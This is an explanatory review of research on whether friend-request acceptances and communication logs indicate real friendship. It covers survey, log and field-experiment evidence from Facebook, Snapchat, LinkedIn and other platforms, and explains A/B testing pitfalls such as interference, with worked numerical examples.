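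People may not think of everyone they don't know as a stranger. *Privacy4ICTD in India* (2014) reports a survey in which 5% of participants said they would accept friend requests from strangers, but 27% would accept them from people from their hometown and about 20% from someone of the opposite sex, even though the same unknown person could belong to all three groups.

How quickly someone accepts a friend request doesn't show why they accepted it. Hu and Wang (2011), in *How people make friends in social networking sites*, studied Wealink, a Chinese professional network where 67% of acceptances came within a day of the request. They think many users accepted out of courtesy, but people who recognised a friend would also have answered quickly. About 16% of acceptances took more than a month, so a few weeks of silence doesn't mean the request was refused. The data include 273,209 accepted requests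 and only 186 still pending, too few to show much about why people decline.

After years of such decisions, users have people they hardly know on their friend lists. *Study reveals the number of Facebook 'friends' college students can actually identify* (Dolan, 2016) describes a game in which more than 4,000 players tried to name their own Facebook friends from photos. They got 72.7% right. The rate was 80.1% among players with the fewest friends and 64.7% among those with the most. Players had only 90 seconds, and it is easy to forget the name of someone you know. But people rarely forget a close friend's name, so probably at least a quarter of these friendships were not close.

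Counting acceptances also misses some real relationships. One of Rashtian's interviewees turned down a former close colleague because of some things she did. Another preferred having strangers on Facebook to having a neighbour's son, because the strangers wouldn't report back to the interviewee's father.

### Friendships that only one person would name

Suppose Ana thinks of Ben as a friend, but Ben thinks of Ana as someone he used to work with. If he accepts her request, the platform records the same friendship as it would if he also thought of her as a friend.

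People often seem to differ on whether they are friends. Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Reciprocity and Directionality of Friendship Ties in Promoting Behavioral Change*, analysed a survey at an American university in which participants rated their closeness to each other from 0 (not familiar) to 7 (very close). The researchers counted any rating above 2 as naming a friend. Of the 698 pairs in which at least one person named the other, only 315 (45%) were mutual. In three other datasets, the mutual share ranged from 34% to 49%.

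These percentages are shares of pairs, and the mutual share is higher if we count each time one person named another. The 315 mutual pairs contain 630 namings, because each person named the other, and the one-sided pairs add 383. So 62% of all namings were returned.

In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), Almaatouq's team also asked 84 students to predict how the others would rate them. The students expected 94% of the people they named as friends to name them back, but only about 70% did. Because 53% of the friendships were mutual when each pair is counted once, comparing 94% with 53% would exaggerate the students' optimism. Ana may therefore send Ben a request because she sincerely but mistakenly believes that he considers her a friend. Almaatouq and colleagues suspect that status is part of the reason, because people name popular acquaintances they would like to have as friends, and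 popular people can choose whose friendship to return.

Whether a friendship is mutual is one indication of its quality. On the 0 to 7 scale, people in mutual friendships gave each other an average closeness rating of 4.7, modestly higher than the 3.9 in one-sided friendships. A fitness experiment with some of the same participants suggests that mutuality also matters beyond this difference in closeness. Participants could see how active two "buddies" were, and some participants' pay depended on the buddies' progress. They increased their own activity more if the buddies were mutual friends, even after the researchers adjusted for how close the participants said they were. Buddies whom a participant named, but who didn't name the participant, had no clear effect. The analysis included only 76 people, so these estimates are rough.

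The surveys don't show that 55% of Facebook friendships are one-sided, because naming someone in a private survey is different from accepting a visible request. Ben could give Ana a 2 in the survey without offending her, but on Facebook she may notice if he never accepts her request. If he accepts out of courtesy, a friendship that was one-sided in the survey becomes mutual on the platform. However, Ana chooses whom to ask, and she may avoid people who seem indifferent to her. The surveys show that people who know each other often disagree about whether they are friends, but they don't measure how often this happens among people connected by an accepted request.

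### What acceptance gets right

A platform records an acceptance only when both people agree, which filters out many unwanted requests. In one part of the field experiment in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation* (2019), a platform showed users 6.8 million suggestions of people with whom they had one thing in common but no mutual friends. The users sent about 34,000 requests, and the recipients accepted about 5,800, or 17%. Some of the other recipients may never have looked at their requests. Even so, counting requests as successes would have produced a total nearly six times as high as counting acceptances.

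Accepting the wrong person can also cause problems. Ben's new friends can see personal information he shares, comment on his posts and send him messages, so he has a reason to choose carefully. In Rashtian's survey, 91% of the people with no strangers on their friend lists considered whether they knew the sender in real life, as did 68% of those who had strangers on their lists. But users can limit these problems by restricting what a new friend sees or by deleting the friend later, and some accept people because they have these options.

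Accepting a request out of politeness may even help the relationship. *It's not who you know but who you add* (2014) reports an experiment in which adding the owner of a Facebook profile made participants like that person more and feel more similar to them. Tamul (2014), in *Adding on Facebook makes us like new friends more*, argues that adding someone you barely know can affect how the relationship develops. Feeling warmer towards someone whose profile you have added is much less than trust or mutual help, but it could be a first step towards them.

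How strongly an acceptance indicates friendship depends on whom the platform suggests. Suppose people accept 90% of requests from friends and 40% of requests from everyone else. If half of 100 requests come from friends, people will accept 45 requests from friends and 20 from others, so 69% of accepted requests come from friends. If only 20 of the 100 requests come from friends, people will accept 18 from friends and 32 from others, and the share falls to 36%. An acceptance is much weaker evidence of friendship in the second case, even though people are just as careful about whom they accept.

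If Ben accepts Ana's friend request, we know that she wanted a connection with him, or at least pressed the button, and that he allowed it. We still don't know what each of them wanted from it, or whether Ben would call Ana a friend if asked in private. His acceptance is better evidence of friendship if he turns most people down. Alex accepts almost everyone, so his acceptance is very weak evidence of how he feels about Ana. Facebook's predictions take into account how often people have accepted requests before, which favours people like Alex, whose acceptances are the weakest evidence of friendship.

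## Does frequent communication show that two people are close?

Ben can accept Ana's request out of politeness with one tap, but a conversation takes effort from both of them, so messages should be better evidence of friendship than an accepted request. Researchers have tested this by asking people how close they are to their friends and comparing the answers with their communication logs.

### Finding close friends in a log

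Gilbert and Karahalios collected more than 70 variables for each of the 2,184 Facebook friendships that their 35 participants had rated. These included how many words the two people had written on each other's walls (the public message boards on their profiles), how many days had passed since they last communicated, and how much their education differed. They then fitted a model that multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results, with extra terms for combinations of variables and for how strong the participant's ties were with mutual friends.

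The model accounted for 53% of the variation in the ratings of relationship strength. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.10 on average. When the researchers divided the friendships into strong and weak at the average, the model classified 87% correctly. These figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same friendships they had used to set its weights. Most of the participants were students and staff at one university.

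The two variables with the largest weights were the number of days since the pair last communicated on Facebook and the number since they first did. Gilbert and Karahalios explain that these weights are large because some friends had never communicated there. Communicating even once was associated with a much higher rating. This is probably the best evidence for a metric that records only whether two people have exchanged messages.

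In *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior* (2013), Jones, Settle and colleagues asked Facebook users to name their closest friends in real life. For 789 users, they could match the first friend listed to a Facebook account. They paired each of these users with that friend and with another Facebook friend chosen at random. They then counted the user's actions towards each friend over six months, including messages, comments, wall posts, likes and photo tags.

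A model with all the available information identified which pairs were closest friends 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding up the counts was almost as accurate, at 82%. Private messages alone gave 75% and public wall posts 76%, so privacy did not make messages more informative. Knowing whether two people had the same employer or school added little.

These results are strong, but the task was fairly easy because a person's closest friend usually differs a great deal from someone picked at random from their friend list. Jones and colleagues warn that their method may be worse at ranking the rest of the list, where most new friends belong. Ben is unlikely to become Ana's closest friend, but Snapchat wants to know whether he is a better suggestion than Alex.

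The test also contained as many closest friends as other friends, while a real list has one closest friend among perhaps 200. If the model is wrong about 16% of each kind, it will mislabel about 32 of the other 199 as the closest friend. Most of its picks would then be wrong, even though it was right 84% of the time in the balanced test. Some of those 32 will still be close friends, so not all of these mistakes are serious.

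### Why little contact is weaker evidence

*You Never Call, You Never Write* (Wiese et al., 2015) compared 36 people's call and text-message logs with what they reported about their relationships. Frequent or long communication usually meant a strong tie. However, using the logs to separate strong ties from weak ones produced many errors, partly because people had little contact with some of those they were close to.

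An invented example shows why heavy contact and little contact are not equally informative. Suppose Ana has 100 contacts in her phone and feels close to 20 of them:

| | Close to Ana | Not close to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy contact | 10 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) |
| Little contact | 10 (false negatives) | 76 (true negatives) |

Without the log, the odds that a given contact is close to Ana are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Among the people she contacts heavily, the odds are 10 to 4, which is ten times as high. Among the rest, in the bottom row, they are 10 to 76, about half as high as without the log. Most people in that row are not close to her, but that is mainly because most of her contacts aren't. A company that treated little contact as a sign of a poor friendship would misclassify half of her close friends.

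In follow-up interviews, Wiese's participants gave ordinary reasons for these errors. Some saw the person face to face all the time, as with their own child. Others still felt close to a friend who had moved away, or talked mainly over a service the study did not record, such as Skype. The opposite error also occurred, because participants had a lot of contact with some people they did not consider close.

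Gilbert and Karahalios heard similar stories when they asked about ten friendships that their model had predicted badly. One participant rated an old school friend at 0.96, but the model predicted 0.47 because the two talked by phone, email and instant message and rarely used Facebook. Another rated a former neighbour at 0.8, but the model predicted 0.28. The neighbour usually used her three-year-old son's Facebook account to write to the participant.

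The model also predicted 0.44 for a former schoolmate whom the participant rated at 0. "I don't know why he friended me," the participant said. The two had a few dozen friends in common, many of them fairly close to the participant, and this raised the model's prediction. Such errors matter for friend recommendation because platforms often suggest people who have many friends in common with the user.

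Messages are also a small part of the contact between friends. In the diary study *FRIENDS*, 106 adults reported 2,796 contacts with friends. About 70% were in person, and roughly two-thirds of the rest, or about a fifth of the total, were by text. People also divide their texts among several apps. If Snapchat suggests Ana's flatmate to her, the two may add each other but never exchange a message there, because they talk at home.

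### Do people grow closer when they communicate more?

The studies by Gilbert and Karahalios and by Jones and colleagues compare different friendships over a single period. *A Machine Learning Approach to Predicting Continuous Tie Strengths* (2021) criticises earlier Facebook models for doing the same, because relationships change. A platform that wants to improve friendships needs to know both whether close friends communicate a lot and whether two people grow closer when they communicate more.

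In *Growing Closer on Facebook*, Burke and Kraut (2014) asked Facebook users in June, July and August 2011 to rate how close they felt to up to eight of their Facebook friends, from 1 (not at all close) to 7 (extremely close). Each user named up to six people they felt closest to, and the survey added at least two more friends at random. The analysis covers 3,649 users who answered at least two surveys in a row, and 26,134 of their friends. Burke worked at Facebook, which gave the study access to the company's logs.

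The named friends had an average rating of 6.0, and the random ones 2.9. An ordinary Facebook friendship was therefore rated, on average, about one point below "somewhat close", the middle of the scale.

For each pair, Burke and Kraut predicted this month's closeness from last month's closeness and from the communication in between:

closeness now = 0.76 × closeness last month + effects of communication + other factors.

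Because the model includes last month's rating, the effects of communication describe changes in closeness rather than the fact that close friends talk more. The model also adjusts for how often the two people talked in person, by phone and elsewhere online. The table gives the estimated change in the user's rating when each activity increases by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between pairs), measured on a logarithmic scale:

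| Activity on Facebook during the month | Change in closeness, in points |
|---|---|
| The friend writes to the user (messages, comments, wall posts) | +0.02 |
| The user writes to the friend | +0.01 |
| The user reads the friend's posts or looks at their profile and photos | +0.02 |
| Either one likes or pokes the other | No clear change |
| The user posts to everyone | −0.02 |
| The friend posts to everyone | −0.03 |

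These effects are very small. A gain of 0.02 points is less than 1% of the 3.1-point gap between a random friend and a named close friend. According to the equation, 76% of each month's gain carries over to the next, so if the extra messages continued every month, the total gain would approach 0.02 / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.08 points.

Facebook activity had little change in closeness to explain, because ratings in one month correlated at 0.91 with ratings in the month before. Last month's closeness and facts about the pair, such as their ages and whether they were related, accounted for 85% of the variation. Contact outside Facebook explained 6.7% of the remaining variation, and activity on Facebook explained 7.1% of what was left after that. The estimated effects of talking in person or by phone look larger than the Facebook effects, at 0.08 and 0.10 points for each step on a five-step scale.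 Burke and Kraut warn against comparing the two directly, because people tend to overestimate how often they talk to someone they feel close to.

Likes and pokes had no clear effect, perhaps because they take little effort and contain no news. They can still lead to more contact. One woman's sister, who had not spoken to her for two years, began to like her pictures, then sent short comments and messages, and finally invited her to visit.

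Users' closeness to friends whose posts they read grew about as much as their closeness to friends who wrote to them. This somewhat supports Snap's practice of counting viewing a friend's content as communication. However, the study measured only how the reader felt. If Ben watches Ana's story every evening, he may feel closer to her without her feeling closer to him.

The average also hides differences between relationships. In Burke and Kraut's supplementary tables, which combine messages, comments and likes in both directions, the gain was 0.05 points for people who weren't related and zero for relatives. It was 0.06 for people who seldom talked through other channels and 0.01 for those who often did. Direct communication on Facebook seems to make more difference to people who have few other ways to keep in touch.

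Friend recommendation mainly concerns new friends, and the evidence about them is thin. Burke and Kraut compared the effect of communication on older friendships with its effect on pairs who had just met or had become Facebook friends within the past two months. They found no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise (0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.03). The effect on new friends could be a few times as large as the effect on old ones, or it could be zero.

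The study also can't establish that the messages caused people to grow closer. If Ana and Ben start working on a project together, they may write to each other more and grow closer for reasons unrelated to their messages. Adjusting for contact elsewhere reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Friends' messages predicted an increase in closeness even when the users' own messages stayed the same, which is a little more suggestive of a causal effect, but a friend may also write more because the relationship is already getting warmer. The participants were also 13.5 years older on average than a random sample of Facebook users and had more friends, and they had named most of the friendships in the study as close.

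Experiments give better evidence about whether communication causes closeness. In *Digital connection, real bonding*, some pairs chatted in writing about a set topic for less than five minutes. In other pairs, each person wrote about the topic alone, knowing that their partner was doing the same and would later read what they had written. Those who chatted felt closer to their partners. So exchanging messages can make people feel closer, at least for a short time. But people can feel closer to a partner straight after an experiment without trusting them or being able to count on their help.

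### What regularity, timing and channels add

A total number of messages leaves out a lot of what a log contains. Suppose Ana exchanges 12 messages with her former landlord about her deposit, on two consecutive afternoons. She also exchanges 12 with Ben, two on each of six Sundays:

| | Landlord | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12 | 12 |
| Days with messages | 2 | 6 |
| Separate bursts of messages | 1 | 6 |
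| Days from first to last message | 1 | 35 |

A metric that counts messages gives the two men the same score, but any of the other three measures separates them. In *Going beyond communication intensity for estimating tie strengths in social networks*, Ureña-Carrion, Saramäki and Kivelä (2020) tested measures like those three on four months of phone calls among 6.5 million customers of a European operator. They defined a burst as a run of calls, each within 26 hours of the one before.

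The researchers had no ratings of closeness for these millions of people. They relied instead on Granovetter's argument that people with strong ties tend to move in the same circles, and measured how far each pair's contacts overlapped:

overlap = contacts they share / contacts that either of them has.

If Ana and Ben have 15 different contacts in total and share 3 of them, their overlap is 0.2. The researchers then tried to use each pair's calls to predict whether their overlap was high or low.

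Nine measures predicted overlap better than the number of calls did, including the time between the first and last call. The best were the number of days with calls, the number of hours with calls and the number of bursts. Pairs tended to share more contacts if they made more of their calls on weekend afternoons, and fewer if they made more of them late at night.

Regular contact is therefore a promising addition to a simple count, but people can share contacts without being close. Two people in the same office, for example, may know all the same people and dislike each other. Overlap would be an especially poor test of suggestions that a platform found among friends of friends, because those people already have a contact in common. A company would need to check these measures against people's own ratings of closeness before relying on them, and to allow for features such as streaks, which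 make contact more regular by rewarding friends for messaging every day.

Balance between the two people may also be informative. The University of Notre Dame's *Study Links Cell Phone Usage and Relationship Strength* describes research on phone records in which ties were more likely to last if both people initiated contact. In the study by Ureña-Carrion and colleagues, balance was not among the nine measures that did better than the number of calls. Both results can be right, since the first concerns whether a tie lasts and the second whether two people share contacts. The first is more relevant here because lasting is closer to what most people want from a friendship. It gives a platform a reason to look at how evenly two people share the effort over time, which is a stricter test than whether each has written at least once.

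People who are close also tend to use several communication channels. *Understanding perceived social support through communication time, frequency, and media multiplexity* (2015) surveyed 476 people and found that how much support they felt they got from friends was related to the number of channels they used with them, how often they communicated, and how much time they spent doing so. Voice calls were related to emotional support in particular. These are self-reported associations, and people may well choose to phone the friends who already support them.

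Adding data from more channels does not always improve predictions much. *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think* (Kqiku and Reinhardt, 2023) used about four weeks of records from volunteers' phones of who communicated with whom and when, but not what they wrote. Fifteen volunteers also let the researchers record their instant messaging on WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Telegram and Threema. This group exchanged about 12 instant messages per contact they labelled a friend, 10 per relative, and 2 per colleague or acquaintance.

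These differences are large, but adding instant messages to the data on calls, texts and emails improved the sorting of contacts into the four groups by only 1.4%. This is probably because people also call and text the friends they message, so the other data already contained most of the information. A platform that has data only on its own messages lacks that information, so its messages may be more useful to it, but it can't recognise close friends who talk somewhere else.

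None of these measures covers what people write to each other. *The meaning of closeness to women and/or LGBTQ+ physicists* (2026) cites earlier research in which about 70% of participants defined closeness by self-disclosure, or telling each other personal things, nearly twice as many as used any other definition. A message count is the same whether Ana tells Ben about her divorce or which platform her train leaves from. Longer exchanges are not a reliable sign of closeness either. In Gilbert and Karahalios's model, friends who exchanged more private messages in a single thread had weaker ties when the model's other variables were held constant. The researchers describe this effect as strong and suggest that close friends may need fewer words to understand each other.

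### How much does one exchange of messages show?

The studies that found a clear link between communication and closeness mostly measured how much existing friends communicated over months. A launch metric such as two-way communication requires much less, since Ana and Ben meet it whether they exchange two messages or two hundred.

Passing this lower bar is weaker evidence that two people are close. Suppose Ana has exchanged at least one message in each direction with 18 of the 20 contacts she is close to and 40 of her other 80. Only 18 of the 58 people who pass are close to her, or 31%, compared with 71% of those she had heavy contact with. But only 2 of the 42 who fail are close to her. In this example, the test is much more reliable for ruling out closeness than for confirming it.

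Gilbert and Karahalios found the largest difference between friends who had never communicated on Facebook and friends who had done so once. Their participants had been on Facebook for at least a year, so many pairs had had plenty of time to write. People who became friends this week have had only a few days, so silence is weaker evidence that they aren't close. A message is also weaker evidence that they are, since people may greet a new contact and never write again.

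Snap's researchers have used a single exchange as a minimum requirement rather than a measure of closeness. Seth, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in Friendship Network Behaviors*, studied Snapchat users in 73 countries. To avoid noise from people who rarely engage with each other, they kept only pairs in which each person had sent the other at least one direct chat or picture in a month. They then measured the strength of each tie by the total number of chats and pictures the pair had exchanged.

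Seth and colleagues did not compare that total with what the users felt about each other. Users spent longer on the stories of friends they exchanged more messages with, but the difference was about a tenth of a second for a typical increase in messages. How much friends messaged each other also varied by country, so the researchers adjusted the totals within each country. A company that uses the same threshold everywhere may therefore be requiring a closer friendship in one country than in another.

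Researchers still often measure closeness by counting interactions, without asking people how close they feel. *Tied In on TikTok* (2026) defines the strength of a tie as the number of comments two users have exchanged. Most pairs in its data interacted only once. Pairs who exchanged more comments wrote in a more positive tone. This is some independent evidence of warmth, though people may be friendlier in public comments than they feel.

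A launch metric can be useful even if it misjudges some pairs. In an A/B test, a company compares averages over millions of people, so errors that are equally common in both groups largely cancel out. The comparison becomes misleading when the change being tested affects how common the errors are. Suppose the current version of Snapchat's Quick Add mostly suggests people whom Ana sees every day, and a new version mostly suggests equally close friends who live in other cities. The new version will lead to more conversations on Snapchat, because Ana needs the app more to talk to friends who live far away. The company would record an improvement in friendship quality even though the suggested friends are no closer to Ana than before.

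Even when the messages come from close friends, the metric doesn't show whether the recommendation brought them closer. Ana and Ben liked each other when they worked together, and a lively conversation on Snapchat may reflect that earlier friendship. They might have had the same conversation by text message if Snapchat had never suggested Ben to Ana. To measure the suggestion's effect, a researcher would have to compare them with similar pairs who never received the suggestion.

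## What do experiments show that friend recommendations change?

Researchers can create comparable groups of pairs by randomly choosing who sees a suggestion or what it shows. Without randomisation, they can get even the direction of an effect wrong. On one large social network, pairs with more in common were less likely to become friends, but telling people what they had in common made friendships more likely.

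### Showing people what they have in common

That finding comes from the field experiment in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*. Users looked through cards that each showed one person who wasn't yet their friend. If the two shared a city, an employer, a hometown, a school or a page they had both liked, each shared item had a random 50% chance of appearing on the card. The experiment covered more than 50 million pairs over a few weeks. The person on the card got the same friend request notification whichever items the viewer saw, so any difference in friendships had to come from the viewers' decisions.

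Displaying what two people had in common raised friend requests by 2.1% for pairs who shared one thing and 8.9% for those who shared three. Friendships rose by 1.3% for pairs who shared one thing and 3.5% for those who shared two. The gain in friendships came from pairs with no mutual friends, among whom friendships rose by 7.3% and 10.3%. When there is a mutual friend, the viewer can already guess that they have something in common with the other person, so they learn little more from the display.

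Among pairs with no mutual friends, displaying a shared trait also raised requests more when the trait was rarer and therefore more surprising. The researchers measured surprise as −log₂(p), where p is the share of profiles that share the trait with the viewer. If 1 profile in 16 shares Ana's hometown, learning that a particular profile does gives her 4 bits of information, and if only 1 in 1,000 does, it gives her about 10.

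These percentages are increases on a very low base. For pairs with one thing in common and no mutual friends, about 85 in every 100,000 viewings led to a friendship, so a 7% increase means about six more. That still adds up to a lot of friendships on a site that shows people vast numbers of cards every day.

The researchers also compared the "quality" of friendships made with and without the display, measured by later likes and comments, and found no loss. But this is a weak test of the friendships that the display caused, because they could be much worse than the rest and barely change the average. Suppose 100 friendships form without the display and 107 with it. If the seven extra friends interact half as much as the others, the average for all 107 falls by only 3%. Likes are also a poor sign of closeness, since Burke and Kraut found no clear link between likes and two people growing closer.

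The experiment also can't show whether the display led people to add more friends overall. The site randomised pairs rather than people, so the same viewer saw some cards with the display and some without. If the display leads Ana to add someone from her hometown instead of someone else she would have added, that counts as a success for the display, even though she adds no more friends in total.

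### Larger networks and more activity

*People You May Know* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports a large experiment on the video app Kwai that randomised users, which is necessary to measure how recommendations affect a person's whole network. Friend recommendations led users to build larger and more varied networks, in which more of the links were mutual and more of a user's contacts were linked to each other. These effects grew over time. Users also posted, viewed and interacted with other people more. The response was stronger among younger users, men, people in big cities and people who had only begun to build a network.

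The increase in mutual links is mildly encouraging, since people in mutual friendships tend to rate each other as closer. But a mutual link on Kwai is still an action on the app. Activity may have increased because users enjoyed talking to their new contacts, or just because they had more videos to watch. VK's friend recommendations also increased time spent in the feed, which its team attributed to the extra content.

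Experiments on companies' internal social networks suggest that recommending the people a user knows best may not produce the most engagement. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe research in which recommending people to newcomers raised both engagement and retention. The most effective ranking put people who were active on the site first, and it did better than ranking by the strength of the evidence that the newcomer and the suggested person were connected. An active colleague gives a newcomer more to read and reply to, whether or not the two know each other well. Tencent's comparison of "intimacy" with the spread of game invitations gave a similar result.

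Platforms can also get engagement from a friendship without any contact between the friends. *ConnectionMind* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that recommends videos by following links between users, their friends, groups, creators and videos. A language model might go from Ana to her friend Ben, then to a video Ben watched. The language model does this directly for the most active 5% to 10% of users, and a smaller model trained to imitate it serves everyone else.

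Meta tested the system on tens of millions of users for several weeks. Watch time rose by 0.43%, or about 15 seconds for someone who watches an hour a day. The number of viewing sessions rose by 0.22%, and exposure, which the team treats as a sign of more varied videos, rose by 0.33%.

This experiment changed which videos people saw, not whom they befriended. It also doesn't show how much friends contributed, because the new system followed links through groups, creators and similarities between videos as well as friends, and used a different kind of model from the old one. In a test on past data, a larger language model that didn't follow the links improved on the old system by much less. The links therefore probably helped, but some of them didn't involve friends.

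Han and colleagues say the recommendations increased users' trust and fostered "a stronger sense of community", but they measured neither directly. They inferred trust from people watching for longer, and community from people watching more often. They also report that a user's viewing tends to overlap with only a few friends, groups or creators, and that these stay much the same over time. The friends who best predict what a user will watch may be those who share the user's taste in videos rather than those the user confides in.

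### Which connections lead to jobs

LinkedIn's experiments measured a much more distant outcome of recommendations, job changes. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022) analysed tests of People You May Know that the company ran between 2015 and 2019. The more than 20 million members who took part made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

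LinkedIn gave randomly chosen members different versions of its ranking model, in which the number of mutual connections was one of the most important inputs. Some versions led members to make more weak connections, and others fewer.

The researchers measured the strength of a connection by the number of messages two members exchanged after connecting and, separately, by how much their networks overlapped beforehand. The second measure is essentially the one Ureña-Carrion and colleagues used for phone calls. Neither measure involves asking members how close they feel.

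Suppose Ben works at a company. If Ana reports working there too at least a year later, and the two have been connected for at least a year by then, that counts as a "job transmission." The definition doesn't require Ben to have told Ana about the job or recommended her.

The researchers needed an experiment because two engineers who studied together and have 40 contacts in common may well end up at the same company even if they never connect on LinkedIn. In ordinary comparisons of LinkedIn members, stronger ties were associated with more job transmissions, as in earlier studies of Facebook. Some scholars called this the "paradox of weak ties" because it seemed to contradict Granovetter.

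To deal with this problem, the researchers first estimated how many weak and strong connections each version of the ranking had caused, then related only the differences between versions in these numbers to members' later jobs. Suppose one version leads to 0.2 more weak connections per member than another and makes no difference to strong ones. If 2 more members in every 10,000 then change jobs, each extra weak connection accounts for 0.0002 / 0.2 = 0.001 job changes, or one for every 1,000 connections. This works only if the versions affected jobs solely through the connections they created. In support of that assumption, the researchers found that the versions made no considerable difference to how much members posted, commented or messaged.

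The experiments reversed the earlier result. When the researchers measured strength by messages, the weakest new connections raised the chance of a job transmission most and the strongest raised it least, with little difference among those in between. When they measured it by mutual connections, the chance rose up to about ten mutual connections and then fell. The estimated probability that any single connection led to a job was a fraction of a percent.

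A contact is useful to a job-seeker if he knows something she doesn't and is willing to help. Acquaintances are more likely than close friends to have such news, as Granovetter argued, but someone with almost no link to Ana has little reason to help her. Some invented numbers show how these two tendencies could produce the curve:

| Mutual connections | Knows of an opening that Ana doesn't | Helps her get it | Chance of a job |
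|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 3% | 15% | 0.45% |
| 40 | 0.5% | 40% | 0.20% |

The contact with 40 mutual connections is the most willing to help, but he has little news for her. The experiments didn't test this explanation, though it fits their results.

Ana could therefore owe her job to someone she has messaged once. If LinkedIn judged new connections by how many messages followed, it would favour the kind that did least for people's careers. Any metric that treats more communication as better has this problem, at least on a professional network. People on Snapchat are mostly not looking for a job, so the result is little evidence of which suggestions would serve them best.

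The evidence for the curve comes from an analysis of individual connections in the 2015 experiments, but when the researchers compared members instead, they didn't have enough data to confirm the differences between weak, medium and strong ties. The result for messages is also harder to interpret than the result for mutual connections, because members chose how much to write after they had connected. In the 2019 experiments, weak ties led to more job applications in industries that use a lot of software, while strong ties led to more in industries that use less.

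### A friendship belongs to both groups

Rajkumar and colleagues counted only connections that each member initiated from a suggestion. Counting all new connections would have been misleading because treated members can connect with untreated ones. This is called interference: one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

Suppose a small network has 1,000 users and gives half of them a new version of its friend suggestions. With the old version, each user starts one friendship a week. With the new one, each starts two. Users pick friends from both groups equally often, so the 1,500 friendships they start give every user 1.5 friendships that somebody else started:

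| | Started by the user | Started by others | New friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: users with the new version | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Test: users with the old version | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Everyone has the old version | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone has the new version | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The test shows a gain of one friend per user, or 40%. A full launch would bring a gain of two, or 100%. LinkedIn's researchers counted only the friendships that users started, because this gives the right percentage.

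That solution doesn't work when a company wants to know whether users post more or come back more often, because it can't separate the effect of the friends Ben found from the effect of the friends who found him. LinkedIn's researchers checked that members shown different versions received similar numbers of invitations. This rules out a difference in invitations between the groups, but not a change that affects both equally, as in the table.

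Competition for space can also cause the opposite error, making a test overstate the gain, as in Yu's example of promoting people who have stopped using Snapchat. Suppose ten of Ana's contacts have left and her list has room for one of them. If a test promotes only one of the ten, he gets the place every time. If getting the place brings back 5% of such people, the test shows a gain of 5 percentage points. After a launch, all ten are promoted and each gets the place a tenth of the time, so the gain is about 0.5 points.

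### Testing searchers and candidates

Snap calls the person who sees suggestions the searcher and the person being suggested the candidate. Everyone can be both, so Ben might see the old version of Quick Add while the new version promotes him to Ana. To handle this, Yu's team built a system that can run searcher-side tests, which randomise the people who see suggestions, and candidate-side tests, which randomise the people being suggested.

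Snap might need both kinds of test to evaluate the promotion of lapsed users. In a searcher-side test, all ten of Ana's lapsed contacts compete for the place on her list, as they would after a launch, so Snap can see how many requests she sends and whether the promoted contacts displace people she would rather have added. But it can't easily tell whether the contacts come back because of the change, since each also appears on the lists of searchers who have the old version. A candidate-side test can compare the return rates of promoted and unpromoted people, but it risks the tenfold error above. Yu says the two kinds of test together give a more accurate estimate of a launch's effect, but doesn't publish a comparison.

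Candidate-side tests are also difficult to run because two candidates may need the same position in a list. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem at LinkedIn. Suppose the old model ranks four candidates for Ana as Alex, Ben, Chris, Dana, and the new model reverses the order. The test assigns Alex and Ben to the old model and Chris and Dana to the new one. Ideally, each would appear where their assigned model ranks them, but that would put both Alex and Dana first and both Ben and Chris second.

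Nandy and colleagues' method merges the two rankings and breaks ties at random, which could produce the order Alex, Dana, Ben, Chris. They measure inaccuracy as the average squared distance between each person's actual and ideal places, here (0² + 1² + 1² + 2²) / 4 = 1.5. Perfect accuracy is impossible when candidates have the same ideal place, but the method gives neither group an advantage. LinkedIn has used it for connection recommendations.

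Ben's opinion of a friendship counts as much as Ana's, so it matters which side a company tests when it measures friendship quality. A survey of searchers could find that Ana is delighted with her new friends but miss that the candidates she added feel pestered.

### When the treatment changes the network

Researchers have other ways to correct for interference, but they are hard to apply to friend recommendation. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (Kuriksha and Hung, 2026) studies changes to the link between two people, such as a new calling feature. A platform randomly assigns users to two groups. If two friends are in different groups, a coin toss decides which version they get.

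If every user takes part, someone in the treated group has the new feature with about three-quarters of their friends, and someone in the control group with about a quarter. The difference between the groups is therefore only half the difference between everyone having the feature and nobody having it. Kuriksha and Hung correct for this by doubling the measured effect. They assume that the experiment leaves the network unchanged, or nearly so, but a friend recommendation that works will change it.

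Trencséni (2026) simulated features that add friendships in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*. Each simulated user posts a baseline amount plus a little more for everything their friends post, so new friendships lead to more posting, which leads friends to post more in turn. The networks had 100,000 users with an average of 20 friends each, and treated users added between 0.5 and 5 friends on average.

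As a simplified example, suppose everyone posts once a day, plus 0.025 posts for each post their friends make. With 20 friends each, people settle at 1 / (1 − 0.025 × 20) = 2 posts a day. Suppose a new feature then leads each user who has it to add one friend. After a full launch, everyone has 22 friends, because each person adds one friend and is added by someone else. Posting rises to 1 / (1 − 0.025 × 22) = 2.22 posts a day.

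In a test on half the users, treated users end up with an average of 21.5 friends and control users with 20.5. Treated users post about 2.13 times a day and control users about 2.08. This difference of 0.05 posts a day is less than a quarter of the 0.22 that a launch would add, because the control users also gain friends and see more posts.

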